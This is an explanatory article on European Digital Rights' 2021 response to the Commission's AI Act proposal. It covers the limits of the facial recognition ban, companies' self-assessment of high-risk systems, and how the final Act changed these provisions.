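# EDRi's response to the April 2021 AI Act proposal under Claire Fernandez

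## What did the Commission propose in April 2021, and who answered for EDRi?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It began as a draft that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 21 April 2021 as COM(2021) 206. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations with an office in Brussels, responded the same day. In *EU’s AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination* (2021), EDRi welcomed the principle that some uses of AI are unacceptable and that the law should ban them, but objected that the bans covered too little and that companies selling high-risk systems would mostly check those systems themselves. Claire Fernandez led EDRi at the time, but others gave its response, chiefly Sarah Chander, the network's senior policy lead on AI.

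### Product safety law, applied to software

The Commission based its AI proposal on the method the EU has long used to regulate products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers set safety requirements, the manufacturer shows before sale that the product meets them, and national authorities monitor the market afterwards. For some products, an independent organisation called a notified body has to do the checking. The proposal's annexes listed twelve existing laws covering products from machinery to medical devices. An AI system that served as a safety component in one of those products would count as high-risk if the product already needed an outside check. The company behind a hiring tool would sign a "declaration of conformity", as a toymaker does.

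The European Commission's aim was partly commercial. In its launch press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the Commission promised more AI investment and uptake alongside safety and fundamental rights. Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager said in the release that the rules would "intervene where strictly needed".

EDRi doubted that the method suited the problem. It wrote that most of the requirements "naively rely on AI developers to implement technical solutions to complex social issues". A lift, for example, is safe or unsafe in much the same way in every building. But whether software that scores benefit claims treats people fairly depends a great deal on which authority uses it, on whom, and what happens to a person with a bad score, and the developer controls only some of this.

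In the memorandum that opens the proposal, the European Commission described options it had considered, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, citing low compliance costs as one reason. Its 2020 public consultation drew 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business associations. More than half of the respondents who gave a view on enforcement wanted self-assessment before sale combined with enforcement afterwards, which the Commission noted was especially popular with business associations. Self-assessment, the feature EDRi disliked most, therefore had real support in the consultation, though much of that support came from those who would be assessing themselves.

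### Four levels of risk

The Commission sorted uses of AI by risk. It proposed to ban a few practices whose risk it considered unacceptable. Providers could sell high-risk systems only after meeting requirements such as those on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For a limited group of other systems, the only new duty was to be transparent, for instance by letting people know that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. All remaining systems had no new obligations. The memorandum puts these last two groups into one class, "low or minimal risk", which is why some accounts list three levels of risk and others four.

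The bans sat in Article 5, and there were four of them:

- AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.
- AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of a group, such as children or people with disabilities, to distort behaviour with the same likely harm.
- Social scoring by public authorities, meaning the rating of people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.
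- Real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces (live facial recognition is the usual case), subject to exceptions.

Each ban applied only to certain actors or only when certain harm followed. The social scoring ban, for example, did not cover a private company that scored its customers. EDRi objected particularly to the harm condition in a longer critique published shortly after the launch, *EU’s AI law needs major changes to prevent discrimination and mass surveillance*. In it, Nadia Benaissa of Bits of Freedom, EDRi's Dutch member, argued that the law should forbid exploiting people's age or disability whether or not anyone could show actual harm. The Commission said that data protection, consumer and digital services law could deal with other manipulation of adults. That is a reasonable reply to the complaint that Article 5 left out ordinary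 manipulative advertising, but it does not answer Benaissa's complaint, which concerned the groups that Article 5 named.

The draft focused on high-risk systems. Apart from the safety components described above, the Commission listed these systems in Annex III under eight headings.

| Area in Annex III | Examples |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Real-time and post remote biometric identification |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity |
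| Education | Admission to schools and courses; assessment of students |
| Employment | Screening of job applications; decisions on promotion and dismissal; monitoring of workers |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; credit scores; dispatch of emergency services |
| Law enforcement | Predictions of offending; lie detectors; evaluation of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Risk assessments of travellers; lie detectors; help with asylum and visa decisions |
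| Justice and democratic processes | Help for judges in researching and applying the law |

The draft allowed the uses on this list with conditions, and much of the disagreement was about that. EDRi wanted the law to ban uses including predictive policing, AI at the border and AI that decides access to essential public services, all three of which appear in the table. The Commission regarded listing them as its strictest treatment short of a ban, while EDRi saw it as a way of making these systems legal. EDRi also wanted a ban on the automated recognition of sensitive traits such as race, gender identity or disability. The draft required little more than telling people about "biometric categorisation" of this kind.

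### Who has to do what

The proposal divided duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who puts it to use. (The draft called the deployer the "user", a confusing word, since the user of a policing system is the police force and not the person it flags.)

Suppose a city buys software to decide who keeps a housing benefit. The software company, as provider, has most of the obligations. It has to write technical documentation that covers, among other things, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, how accurate the system is for particular groups of people, and what risks of discrimination the company can foresee. It also has to put the system through a conformity assessment, which providers could do themselves for nearly all systems listed in Annex III. It then signs the declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility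 and enters the system in a public EU database. The city, as deployer, has to follow the instructions, monitor how the system runs and keep its logs.

The benefit claimants have almost no role in this arrangement. EDRi pointed out that the transparency rules for high-risk systems mainly required providers to inform deployers, that the database would record systems put on the market but not the authorities using them, and that a person harmed by a system gained almost no means of redress against the deployer. The Commission held that traceability and strong controls after sale would make effective redress possible. Documentation helps a claimant who already has a case under another law, but someone who never learns that software was involved will not look for the documentation. EDRi wanted the AI law itself to give that person rights.

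EDRi had in mind a recent case in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused about 30,000 families of benefits fraud. EDRi's *Annual Report* (2022), which covers 2021, describes one of the accused, Janet Ramesar, a mother in The Hague who received a demand for €40,000, lost her job and then lost custody of her son. The harm in her case came from a public authority acting on its suspicions, so checking the supplier's paperwork would have caught little of it.

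### EDRi and Claire Fernandez

EDRi described itself in 2021 as a collective of more than 45 NGOs, experts, advocates and academics. It has since grown, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 47 members, 12 affiliates and 9 observers, among them Bits of Freedom, the Panoptykon Foundation in Poland and the international group Access Now. The Brussels office coordinates the network's work on EU law, while members also run their own campaigns and court cases at home. In May 2022 the office had 16 people, including an intern, and six of them worked on policy.

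Fernandez came to EDRi from human rights and anti-racism work. According to EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Claire Fernandez!* (2018), she represented the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in Bosnia and Kosovo from 2008 to 2010, then advised the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights. She later worked as an independent consultant before becoming deputy director of the European Network Against Racism in February 2013. She started as EDRi's executive director on 19 November 2018, responsible for its strategy, finances and daily management.

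Fernandez's brief was to "burst the digital rights bubble", as she put it in *EDRi's leadership transition* (2024). In practice, this meant working with organisations that did not think of themselves as digital. Under her, EDRi and the Digital Freedom Fund, a funder of digital rights litigation, brought together 30 participants from racial justice groups, social justice groups, digital rights organisations and funders to plan a "decolonising" programme for the field. EDRi's partners on the AI Act included the European Disability Forum, the criminal justice group Fair Trials and PICUM, which works for undocumented migrants. The heavy emphasis on policing, borders and welfare in EDRi's response fits this direction well, but it is hard to say how much of it came from Fernandez personally.

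Fernandez announced in December 2024 that she would step down, and left in June 2025. By then, EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Amber Sinha* (2025) had named her successor, a former head of the Centre for Internet and Society in India. Three managers ran the office until Sinha started in December 2025.

### Whose words were they?

Chander and others in the network, rather than EDRi's director, voiced its criticism in 2021. The reaction of 21 April quotes Chander and Lotte Houwing of Bits of Freedom. Chander said that the proposal "allows too wide a scope for self-regulation by companies profiting from AI", which the press then picked up. The longer analysis has Chander's name at the foot and quotes people from around the network. In one of its most pointed passages, Daniel Leufer of Access Now compared guessing someone's politics from their face to 19th-century physiognomy. Chander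 alone signed the next day's opinion piece for Euronews, *EU's new artificial intelligence law risks enabling Orwellian surveillance states* (2021).

No 2021 statement by Fernandez on the proposal has come to light. In her printed foreword to that year's annual report, a short appeal for support, she wrote that many digital rights issues go overlooked but did not mention the AI Act. When she wrote about the law in December 2024, she used "we" and referred to the coalition that EDRi had led. She led the organisation that took these positions, but the arguments are best attributed to Chander, to the members who made them, or to EDRi as a body.

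EDRi's main texts of 2021 on the law, in order, were these:

- 12 January: an open letter to six commissioners, EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), which asked for bans before the draft existed.
- April: a letter from 56 civil society groups for a ban on biometric mass surveillance.
- 21 April: the same-day reaction to the proposal.
- Shortly afterwards: the longer analysis, with first recommendations.
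- 3 August: a formal submission to the Commission, EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021).
- 30 November: a joint statement, EDRi's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), addressed to the lawmakers who would amend the draft.

Many organisations signed the November statement, but the exact number is unclear. The text mentions 114 organisations, while the web page that launched it, EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), lists EDRi and 119 others. The page also names nine organisations as drafters. Late signatures probably explain the difference in the totals.

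In its annual report, EDRi later called the bans in Article 5 a direct result of its advocacy and coalition-building, and quoted an unnamed member of Vestager's cabinet on the influence of NGOs: "I would not have imagined this a year ago". The timing is consistent with that claim, since the January letter asked for prohibitions and the April draft contained some. But EDRi was reporting on its own success and cited only one unnamed official in support. The claim is also slightly at odds with EDRi's complaints about how little Article 5 covered, though EDRi may have helped persuade the Commission to include bans without getting most of the detail it wanted.

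The draft took more than three years to become law. The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, had drafted a first set of changes by 29 November 2021, the date of its *Presidency compromise text* (2021). Negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament reached a deal in December 2023. The governments unanimously gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, as Brussels Signal's *European Council unanimously approves Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reported. The final regulation, (EU) 2024/1689, is dated 13 June 2024. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August, and its prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025. On 19 November 2025, five months after Fernandez left EDRi, the Commission proposed to amend it through the Digital Omnibus, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

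## Why did EDRi say the ban on live facial recognition would not stop mass surveillance?

EDRi argued that the ban covered only live identification by police, and that its exceptions would keep the cameras in place anyway. It was campaigning at the time with other groups, under the name Reclaim Your Face, for a full ban on "biometric mass surveillance", its term for indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometrics in publicly accessible spaces. In *European Commission proposal for new AI Regulation* (2021), the campaign welcomed the Commission's acknowledgement that live identification can cause a "feeling of constant surveillance", but accused it of then permitting some of what it had condemned. EDRi called the draft "a small but significant step in the right direction" in *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021), and detailed its objections in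 its August submission.

### What Article 5 banned

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, when the operator does not know in advance who will be present. Unlocking a phone with your face is different because the phone only checks whether you are its owner. The Commission did not restrict such checks.

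*AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission presentation to member governments, lists five conditions that all had to be met for the ban in Article 5(1)(d) to apply. The system had to be used for law enforcement and had to identify people, at a distance, in real time, in a place open to the public. Shops, cinemas and stations counted as open to the public, even behind a ticket barrier. "Real time" included short delays, so that police could not avoid the ban by pausing briefly before each search. The draft did not say how long a delay had to be before it became "significant" and the ban no longer applied.

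Police could still identify people live where this was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- A targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children.
- Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack.
- Detecting, finding, identifying or prosecuting someone suspected of an offence on the European Arrest Warrant list, which has 32 entries, if national law set a maximum sentence of at least three years.

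Article 5(2) also required police to weigh the harm they wanted to prevent against the effect on everyone's rights, and to limit the search in time, place and the people sought. Article 5(3) required permission for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In urgent cases, police could start the search without permission and request it during or afterwards, with no deadline. Under Article 5(4), the exceptions applied only in countries that passed a law allowing them, so the ban remained complete everywhere else.

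Gross gave the example of a wanted murderer on the train from Madrid to Barcelona. If Spain had passed such a law, police could get permission to switch on live identification at the station for a limited period.

### How wide were the exceptions?

EDRi thought police could use the ban's exceptions to justify a wide range of surveillance. It pointed out that the arrest warrant list includes counterfeiting money, forging official documents and trafficking in endangered plants. The three-year threshold also excluded fewer cases than it might seem to, because it was based on the maximum sentence for an offence, not the sentence a particular suspect was likely to get.

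EDRi also read "potential victims of crime" as allowing a search whenever a crime might have happened. That looks strained, since the victims also had to be "specific", but the Commission's own reading partly supported it. Its *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, slides for its expert group, counted "missing persons where crime cannot be excluded" as potential victims. The slides also treated cases of vulnerable missing people who urgently need medication as threats to life. Few people would object to either search, but both readings stretch exceptions that the draft's preamble called "narrowly defined".

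The authorisation also worried EDRi because a judge could approve a search on "clear indications" supplied by the police force that wanted to run it. Most warrants rely on evidence from the police who request them, so this objection is weak where courts are independent but stronger where they are not. EDRi cited a case that its Polish member, the Panoptykon Foundation, had brought before the European Court of Human Rights over the lack of effective supervision of surveillance in Poland. The Commission could point to other safeguards, including a data protection impact assessment and a rule that two experts confirm each match.

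Fines were another weak point, though EDRi gave them little attention in its submission. Companies that broke Article 5 risked fines of up to €30 million or 6% of turnover, but according to Gross's slides, each country would decide whether to fine its own public authorities. Since this ban applied only to law enforcement, agencies in some countries might have faced no fine for breaking it.

### One search, run three ways

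In an invented example, a camera compares every passing face with a list of people suspected of shoplifting. Police run the search live in a shopping street, a supermarket runs it live at its own entrance, and police run it again on last week's footage from the street.

| The same search | Did Article 5 ban it? | Other rules in the proposal and existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Police, live | Yes; shoplifting fits none of the exceptions | None needed |
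| Supermarket, live | No | High-risk requirements; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Police, last week's footage | No | High-risk requirements; the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police |

On the supermarket, the Commission replied that the GDPR already forbids companies to identify people by their biometrics, with limited exceptions. Gross's example shows how much those exceptions can allow. Since July 2019, the Danish football club Brøndby IF had scanned fans approaching its stadium to pick out those it had banned. To get approval from the Danish data protection authority, the club promised safeguards such as keeping the system off the internet. These safeguards offered some protection against careless use, but EDRi objected to scanning the crowd at all, and said that exemptions in the GDPR had already led to systematic violations of people's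 rights.

The Commission also justified treating recorded footage differently by saying that live identification has an immediate effect and leaves little opportunity for further checks or corrections. EDRi called the distinction "fundamentally arbitrary". It argued that searching recordings can be even more intrusive, because police can combine material from many cameras, places and dates. It also argued that the draft's limits on time, place and authorisation did not apply to such searches.

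The Commission was right that mistakes are harder to catch when facial recognition is live, because an officer who gets an alert has to decide quickly whether to stop someone, while a detective with a recording can look again. But that reason for treating live use differently does little for privacy, since someone deciding whether to join a demonstration has as much to fear from a facial recognition search a week later as from one on the day.

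### Equipment and online photographs

The draft banned only the use of live identification systems, whereas it banned both the sale and use of systems for the other three practices in Article 5. Companies could therefore keep developing the software and selling it to European police forces and abroad. EDRi expected governments to buy cameras and databases for the permitted cases and then look for more ways to use what they had paid for, since switching the system on would require only an authorisation.

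This is a plausible account of how surveillance grows, but a ban on sales would have been hard to combine with any exceptions, because police cannot search for a kidnapped child with a system that nobody may sell them. EDRi's complaint about equipment is therefore hard to separate from its demand for a ban without exceptions.

EDRi also wanted the ban to cover the internet. The draft ban applied only to physical places, which left out companies such as Clearview AI, an American firm that copied photographs of faces from websites and offered police a search engine for them. The Commission's slides for its expert group put "social media comparison (Clearview)" outside the AI proposal and left it to the Law Enforcement Directive. EDRi replied that several data protection authorities, including Hamburg's, had already found that such practices violated people's rights, but that this had not stopped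 Clearview from offering its product to many European police forces.

### What happens when 100,000 people walk past

EDRi also objected that face matching cannot deliver the certainty a prosecution needs. It wrote that biometric identification "can never and will never provide conclusive identification", and cited a 2019 Dutch case in which a court acquitted a defendant because a facial recognition match did not meet the burden of proof. It connected this with the base rate fallacy, the mistake of judging an alarm by the system's accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is.

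Suppose, in another invented case, that 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are wanted. The system detects 90% of wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

A system that sounds 99.9% accurate has produced about 109 alerts, and only 9 of them (8%) are correct, so an officer who treated an alert as proof would usually be wrong.

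The search may still be useful, because it cuts 100,000 people down to 109, whom officers can check by looking at the photographs or asking for identification. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious the suspected crimes are and what happens to the 100 people whom the system flags by mistake. Little harm is done if an officer glances at two pictures and dismisses the alert, but a mistaken arrest does more harm.

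The result also depends heavily on the false alarm rate. London's Metropolitan Police, which EU law does not bind, reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in the year to September 2025. At that rate, the 100,000 passers-by in the example would produce less than one false alert on average. This is the force's own figure, and it does not include the wanted people the system missed. That omission matters because a stricter setting reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. Still, the rate is several hundred times lower than the one in the example, which makes the argument from false alarms much weaker than it looked in 2021, at least for a carefully run system.

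The police scanned the faces of 99,990 people they were not looking for, and better accuracy would not have prevented that. EDRi's main argument was about these people, and it received unusually strong support.

### The data protection authorities wanted a wider ban

On 18 June 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the proposal. EDPB-EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context". The ban would cover private companies and recorded footage, and features such as gait, voice and keystrokes as well as faces. The two bodies also wanted a ban on large-scale identification online.

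Much of their reasoning matched EDRi's. They pointed out that a mass identification system can identify thousands of people in a few hours, so it was unclear what a "significant delay" would change. They said that searching recordings of a political protest could deter people from attending, just as a live search could. They also expected the exceptions to become permanent in practice, because the number of suspects at large would almost always be "high enough" to justify keeping the system running.

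This opinion carries more weight than another campaign statement would have. The Commission said data protection law already dealt with private use, but the authorities that enforce that law were also asking for a ban. However, the opinion was advisory and described itself as a preliminary analysis. It relied on legal principle and offered no evidence on how often live identification had caught or harmed anyone. In its August submission, EDRi asked for the same general ban in almost the same words.

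European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (2021) described a "heated debate" between those who wanted a total ban and those who thought the technology could improve public security if the law set strict limits. Gross's examples make the strongest case for the second view. When someone has kidnapped a child, a live match may lead police to the child within minutes, while searching the recordings a week later may be too late. EDRi answered that no such search is "targeted", because the system has to scan everybody to find one person. Both points are true, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether finding that person justifies scanning everybody else.

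### The law in December 2026

The European Parliament backed a full ban on live identification in June 2023, but gave it up in the negotiations that December, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* reported. The ban with exceptions is now Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act. Prighter, a compliance company, reproduces the final wording of the exceptions, and they have moved in both directions since 2021:

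- The search for victims now covers abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation only, but it also covers missing persons in general.
- A terrorist threat may be "genuine and foreseeable", which is looser than "imminent".
- The maximum sentence for a suspect's offence has to be at least four years, up from three.

The offence list is also shorter. The European Commission's *Annex II* has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery. The list no longer includes counterfeiting and forgery, two of EDRi's examples, but it keeps environmental crime, which in the arrest warrant list includes trafficking in endangered plants.

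Police who start an urgent search without permission now have to request it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data, according to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Countries still need a national law before their police can use any exception.

The Act keeps the basic limits that EDRi criticised. The ban still covers only live use by law enforcement, and private companies remain under the GDPR. Selling the equipment is also still legal, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's other bans cover placing a system on the market as well as using it.

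EDRi got part of what it wanted on internet scraping. Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. This bans Clearview's method for companies as well as the police. However, it targets the collection of images and does not expressly forbid police to search an existing database. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets this ban and the one on live identification, but they are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the text means.

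Lawmakers added rules for recorded footage that were not in the proposal. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police looking for a suspect or a convicted person in recordings must ask a judge or an administrative authority for permission, beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person, or make a decision that harms someone legally based only on a match.

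These rules are much looser than those for live use. They set no list of serious offences and no minimum sentence, so a shoplifting case is enough. Police also do not need permission for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts linked to the offence. That exemption could cover a large share of ordinary searches, since police often use footage to find out who a suspect is. The rules do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027.

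The difference between live and later identification soon mattered in Hungary. In March 2025 its parliament banned gatherings that break its law against portraying homosexuality to minors, a measure aimed at Budapest Pride. Attending a banned gathering became a petty offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify those who took part. Annex II does not list that offence, so identifying marchers live would break Article 5. It is less clear whether police could photograph the march and search the pictures later. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and other rights groups argued that the matching could be fast enough to count as real-time. If it is not, the postponed rules on recorded footage apply, and it is debatable whether a petty offence is a "criminal offence" under those rules. This resembles what the data protection authorities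 had warned about in 2021. The march went ahead in June 2025 with a very large crowd, and the police later said they would not pursue the participants.

National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Early in 2026, a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them.

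## Why did EDRi object to companies checking their own high-risk systems?

EDRi thought companies had too much to gain from passing their own tests. Sarah Chander asked in Euronews (2021) whether "those who profit from AI systems" could assess them fairly. EDRi also doubted that software developers knew enough about people's rights to judge how a system would affect those rights, or could foresee how each buyer would use it. The Commission replied that expertise in auditing AI was still scarce, and businesses worried about overregulation.

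### Who did the checking

Article 43 of the draft law set out who would do the conformity assessment that every high-risk system needed before it could be sold.

| Type of system | Who checked it before sale |
|---|---|
| Seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, welfare and policing | The provider |
| Biometric systems, the remaining area in Annex III | A notified body, or the provider if it had applied official technical standards |
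| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, as part of the existing product check |

Under "internal control", the law's term for a provider's own check, the provider had to confirm that its quality management complied with the law, that its technical documentation showed the system met the requirements, and that it had developed the system as documented. A notified body could go further by examining the training data and running its own tests. Its certificate lasted at most five years.

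Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside check if they follow official standards. The draft kept that option for products containing AI only if the manufacturer also followed standards covering the AI requirements. An AI safety component in a lift would therefore usually get an outside check, while software that scored people for benefit fraud would not.

### A fraud-scoring tool, from developer to city

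Suppose a company develops software that scores welfare claims for likely fraud, and a city buys it. Under the proposal, the checks would have gone like this:

1. The company tests the software and writes the technical documentation.
2. Before the sale, the company carries out internal control. Nobody from outside takes part.
3. The company signs the declaration of conformity, registers the software and adds the CE mark found on toys and appliances. It keeps the paperwork for ten years in case an authority asks for it.
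4. The city uses and monitors the software as instructed, and makes sure that any data it feeds in is relevant. If it suspects a risk to people's rights, it has to stop using the software and tell the company.
5. The company keeps monitoring performance. If it learns of a serious incident or malfunction that breaches laws protecting fundamental rights, it has to tell the national authority within 15 days.
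6. If someone substantially modifies the software, it needs a new assessment.

No authority had to check the software before it began scoring people. An authority could investigate later, but it would need a reason to pick this tool, and the claimants best placed to provide one might not know the tool existed. Existing law might also require the city to carry out a data protection impact assessment, and the draft required it to use the company's information in doing so. This was the closest the proposal came to making the city study the effect on claimants in advance.

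### Could facial recognition companies certify themselves?

In its first long critique, EDRi mistakenly credited the proposal with preventing developers from self-certifying remote biometric identification systems. The European Commission described the draft the same way, writing in its memorandum that these systems "would be subject to third party conformity assessment" and in recital 64 of the preamble that they were the only exception to self-assessment.

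Article 43(1) did not match that description. Under it, a provider of a biometric system that had applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" written by the Commission, could choose between internal control and an outside check by a notified body. The outside check was compulsory only if the provider had not fully applied the standards, or if there were no standards or specifications to apply. Because the articles are binding and the preamble only helps to interpret them, the text allowed self-assessment.

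In its formal submission in August 2021, EDRi called Article 43(1) "a potential loophole" and asked lawmakers to close it. The article let providers of biometric systems check their own systems if they applied harmonised standards. No such standards for the AI law existed in 2021, so the first systems would have needed an outside check by a notified body, and the loophole would have opened gradually. It also covered systems for the police. A public authority would act as the notified body for those systems, but only if the provider chose an outside check.

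### What a developer can test

EDRi argued that even an honest and competent provider could check only part of what mattered. It gave the example of a facial recognition system that meets every technical requirement but still enables mass surveillance in a shopping centre. The provider's paperwork would be the same whether the buyer used the system that way or for something less intrusive.

EDRi made a similar argument about discrimination. The draft relied on good data and checks for possible biases, but EDRi said most systems in many of the Annex III areas would "inevitably exacerbate structural inequalities" because institutions use them in a society that already discriminates.

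An invented example shows how far this is true of the fraud tool. Two districts each have 10,000 claimants, 2% of whom commit fraud. In the past, inspectors checked half the claimants in the first district but only a tenth in the second, and caught every fraud among those they checked.

- First district: 5,000 checks, 100 recorded frauds
- Second district: 1,000 checks, 20 recorded frauds

Software trained on the recorded frauds alone would learn that people in the first district are five times as likely to cheat. Testing it against more of the same records would seem to confirm this. The software would then send more inspectors to the first district, where they would find more fraud.

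A careful developer could catch this error by dividing the frauds by the number of checks, which gives 2% in both districts. So "inevitably" is too strong, and technical checks for bias can do real good. But the developer needs to know whom the city inspected, and perhaps only the city has that information. The city would also still have to decide how to use the corrected scores. It might phone someone with a high score to ask for a missing document, or stop the payments before investigating.

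EDRi also objected that a single assessment is not enough for a system that keeps learning. Article 43(4) partly dealt with this by requiring a new assessment after substantial modifications, but it exempted changes that the provider had planned and documented at the start. A system could therefore change a good deal without a new assessment.

EDRi also complained that public authorities would have to obey instructions written by a private supplier. This was less convincing, because Article 29 left authorities free to organise human oversight in their own way and kept their other legal duties intact, including those under discrimination law.

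Karolina Iwańska of the Panoptykon Foundation predicted in EDRi's critique that the process would become a "superficial 'box ticking' exercise". Whether it did would depend largely on how often authorities inspected the paperwork afterwards, which the proposal left to each country. The European Commission estimated that supervision would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff per country, and countries at the lower end could not carry out many inspections.

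### Who writes the standards?

The draft's requirements were general. For example, training data had to be relevant and representative, and accuracy had to be appropriate. Harmonised standards would turn these requirements into detailed technical instructions. The Commission asks European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not.

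CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and companies supply much of the expertise on their committees. The European AI Fund's *The EU AI Regulation* quoted a summary in which the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius included "private rulemaking" among the draft's main faults. Drawing on their work, EDRi argued that effects on rights are too complex and intangible to standardise well. Engineers can agree on how much weight a cable should hold, but a standard for how many innocent claimants a fraud tool may flag is much harder to write, because that is a political choice about who should bear the harm from mistakes.

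The draft partly addressed this. Under Article 41, the Commission could write its own specifications if the standards were insufficient or if it saw a need to address fundamental rights concerns. That would have put a public body in charge of the detail, but the draft did not oblige the Commission to act. Standards also have a practical advantage that EDRi did not discuss, since without them each provider would decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means.

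### What EDRi wanted instead

EDRi's first critique asked for an independent third party to check compliance with all obligations before anyone used a high-risk system. The EU's data protection authorities also favoured outside checks for high-risk AI in general. By August, EDRi's emphasis had changed. Its submission demanded a compulsory outside check only for biometric systems and concentrated on what deployers should do:

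- Publish a human rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system, after consulting equality bodies, civil society and the people affected. If the deployer could not set out adequate steps to reduce the harm, it should not use the system.
- Register each use in the public EU database, with its purpose and a contact point.
- Tell people when a public authority has used AI in a decision about them, and explain how and why it reached that decision.

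EDRi also wanted people to be able to report a system to the authorities and to seek redress, individually or as a group.

The shift towards deployers followed from EDRi's argument about context, since the city, unlike an outside auditor of the software, knows what it will do with a high score. But an impact assessment is also a self-assessment. A city that has already paid for fraud software and hopes to save money with it has reasons to find the risks acceptable. EDRi relied on consultation and publication to let outsiders challenge a weak assessment, so publication is essential to its proposal.

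### Would outside auditors have done better?

The European Commission said it chose self-assessment because regulation was at an early stage and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". Professional certifiers had long experience with product safety but little with systems that affect rights, so the Commission limited outside checks "at least in an initial phase". Article 43(6) would have let it extend these checks to other Annex III systems later without a new law, after considering how well internal control was working and whether notified bodies had the capacity.

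The shortage of people qualified to do outside checks was a fair reason to start slowly in 2021. Requiring those checks could have produced long queues, or certificates that meant little. But this reason would weaken with time, and Article 43(6) set no date for reviewing the matter.

Businesses had warned the Commission about duplication and overregulation, but its cost estimates do not suggest that outside checks would be ruinous. For an average high-risk system costing €170,000, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, with verification alone equal to about 2% to 4% of the system's price. These were forecasts and averages, and the burden would be heavier for a small company with one cheap product. Delay may have been a bigger worry than cost, because a provider cannot sell a system while waiting for its certificate.

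Notified bodies also have a conflict of interest. Providers pay them, and Article 43 let a provider choose any notified body, which gives these bodies a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness. Article 33 required them to be independent of the companies they assessed and to document how they stayed impartial, but it could not remove that commercial pressure.

The draft also did not require outside assessors to know much about rights. Article 33 required their staff to know about AI technologies, data and the law's technical requirements. Article 59 set similar requirements for national authorities but added fundamental rights. Outside assessors might have caught a provider that exaggerated its accuracy figures, but they probably would not have asked whether a city should be scoring its poorest residents for fraud at all.

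### What the AI Act kept and added

The final law kept the structure that EDRi had criticised. Providers still assess their own systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas, under the rule quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.2*. The law also kept the biometric loophole. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment* reproduces the 2024 wording, which still lets providers that apply the standards choose internal control. The Digital Omnibus has since amended Article 43, as the European Commission's *Article 43* notes, but EDRi's main objections to the Omnibus concerned other provisions.

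EDRi had more success with deployers. Article 27, which had no equivalent in the proposal, requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most Annex III systems. It also covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Deployers must describe how they will use the system, who may be affected, what harm could follow, and what they will do if it occurs, then report the results to the national authority.

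The city with the fraud tool would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary company using AI to screen job applicants would not. Article 27 also leaves out the safeguards in EDRi's version. Deployers do not have to consult the people affected or publish the full assessment, and the article does not expressly bar them from going ahead if they find a serious risk they cannot reduce.

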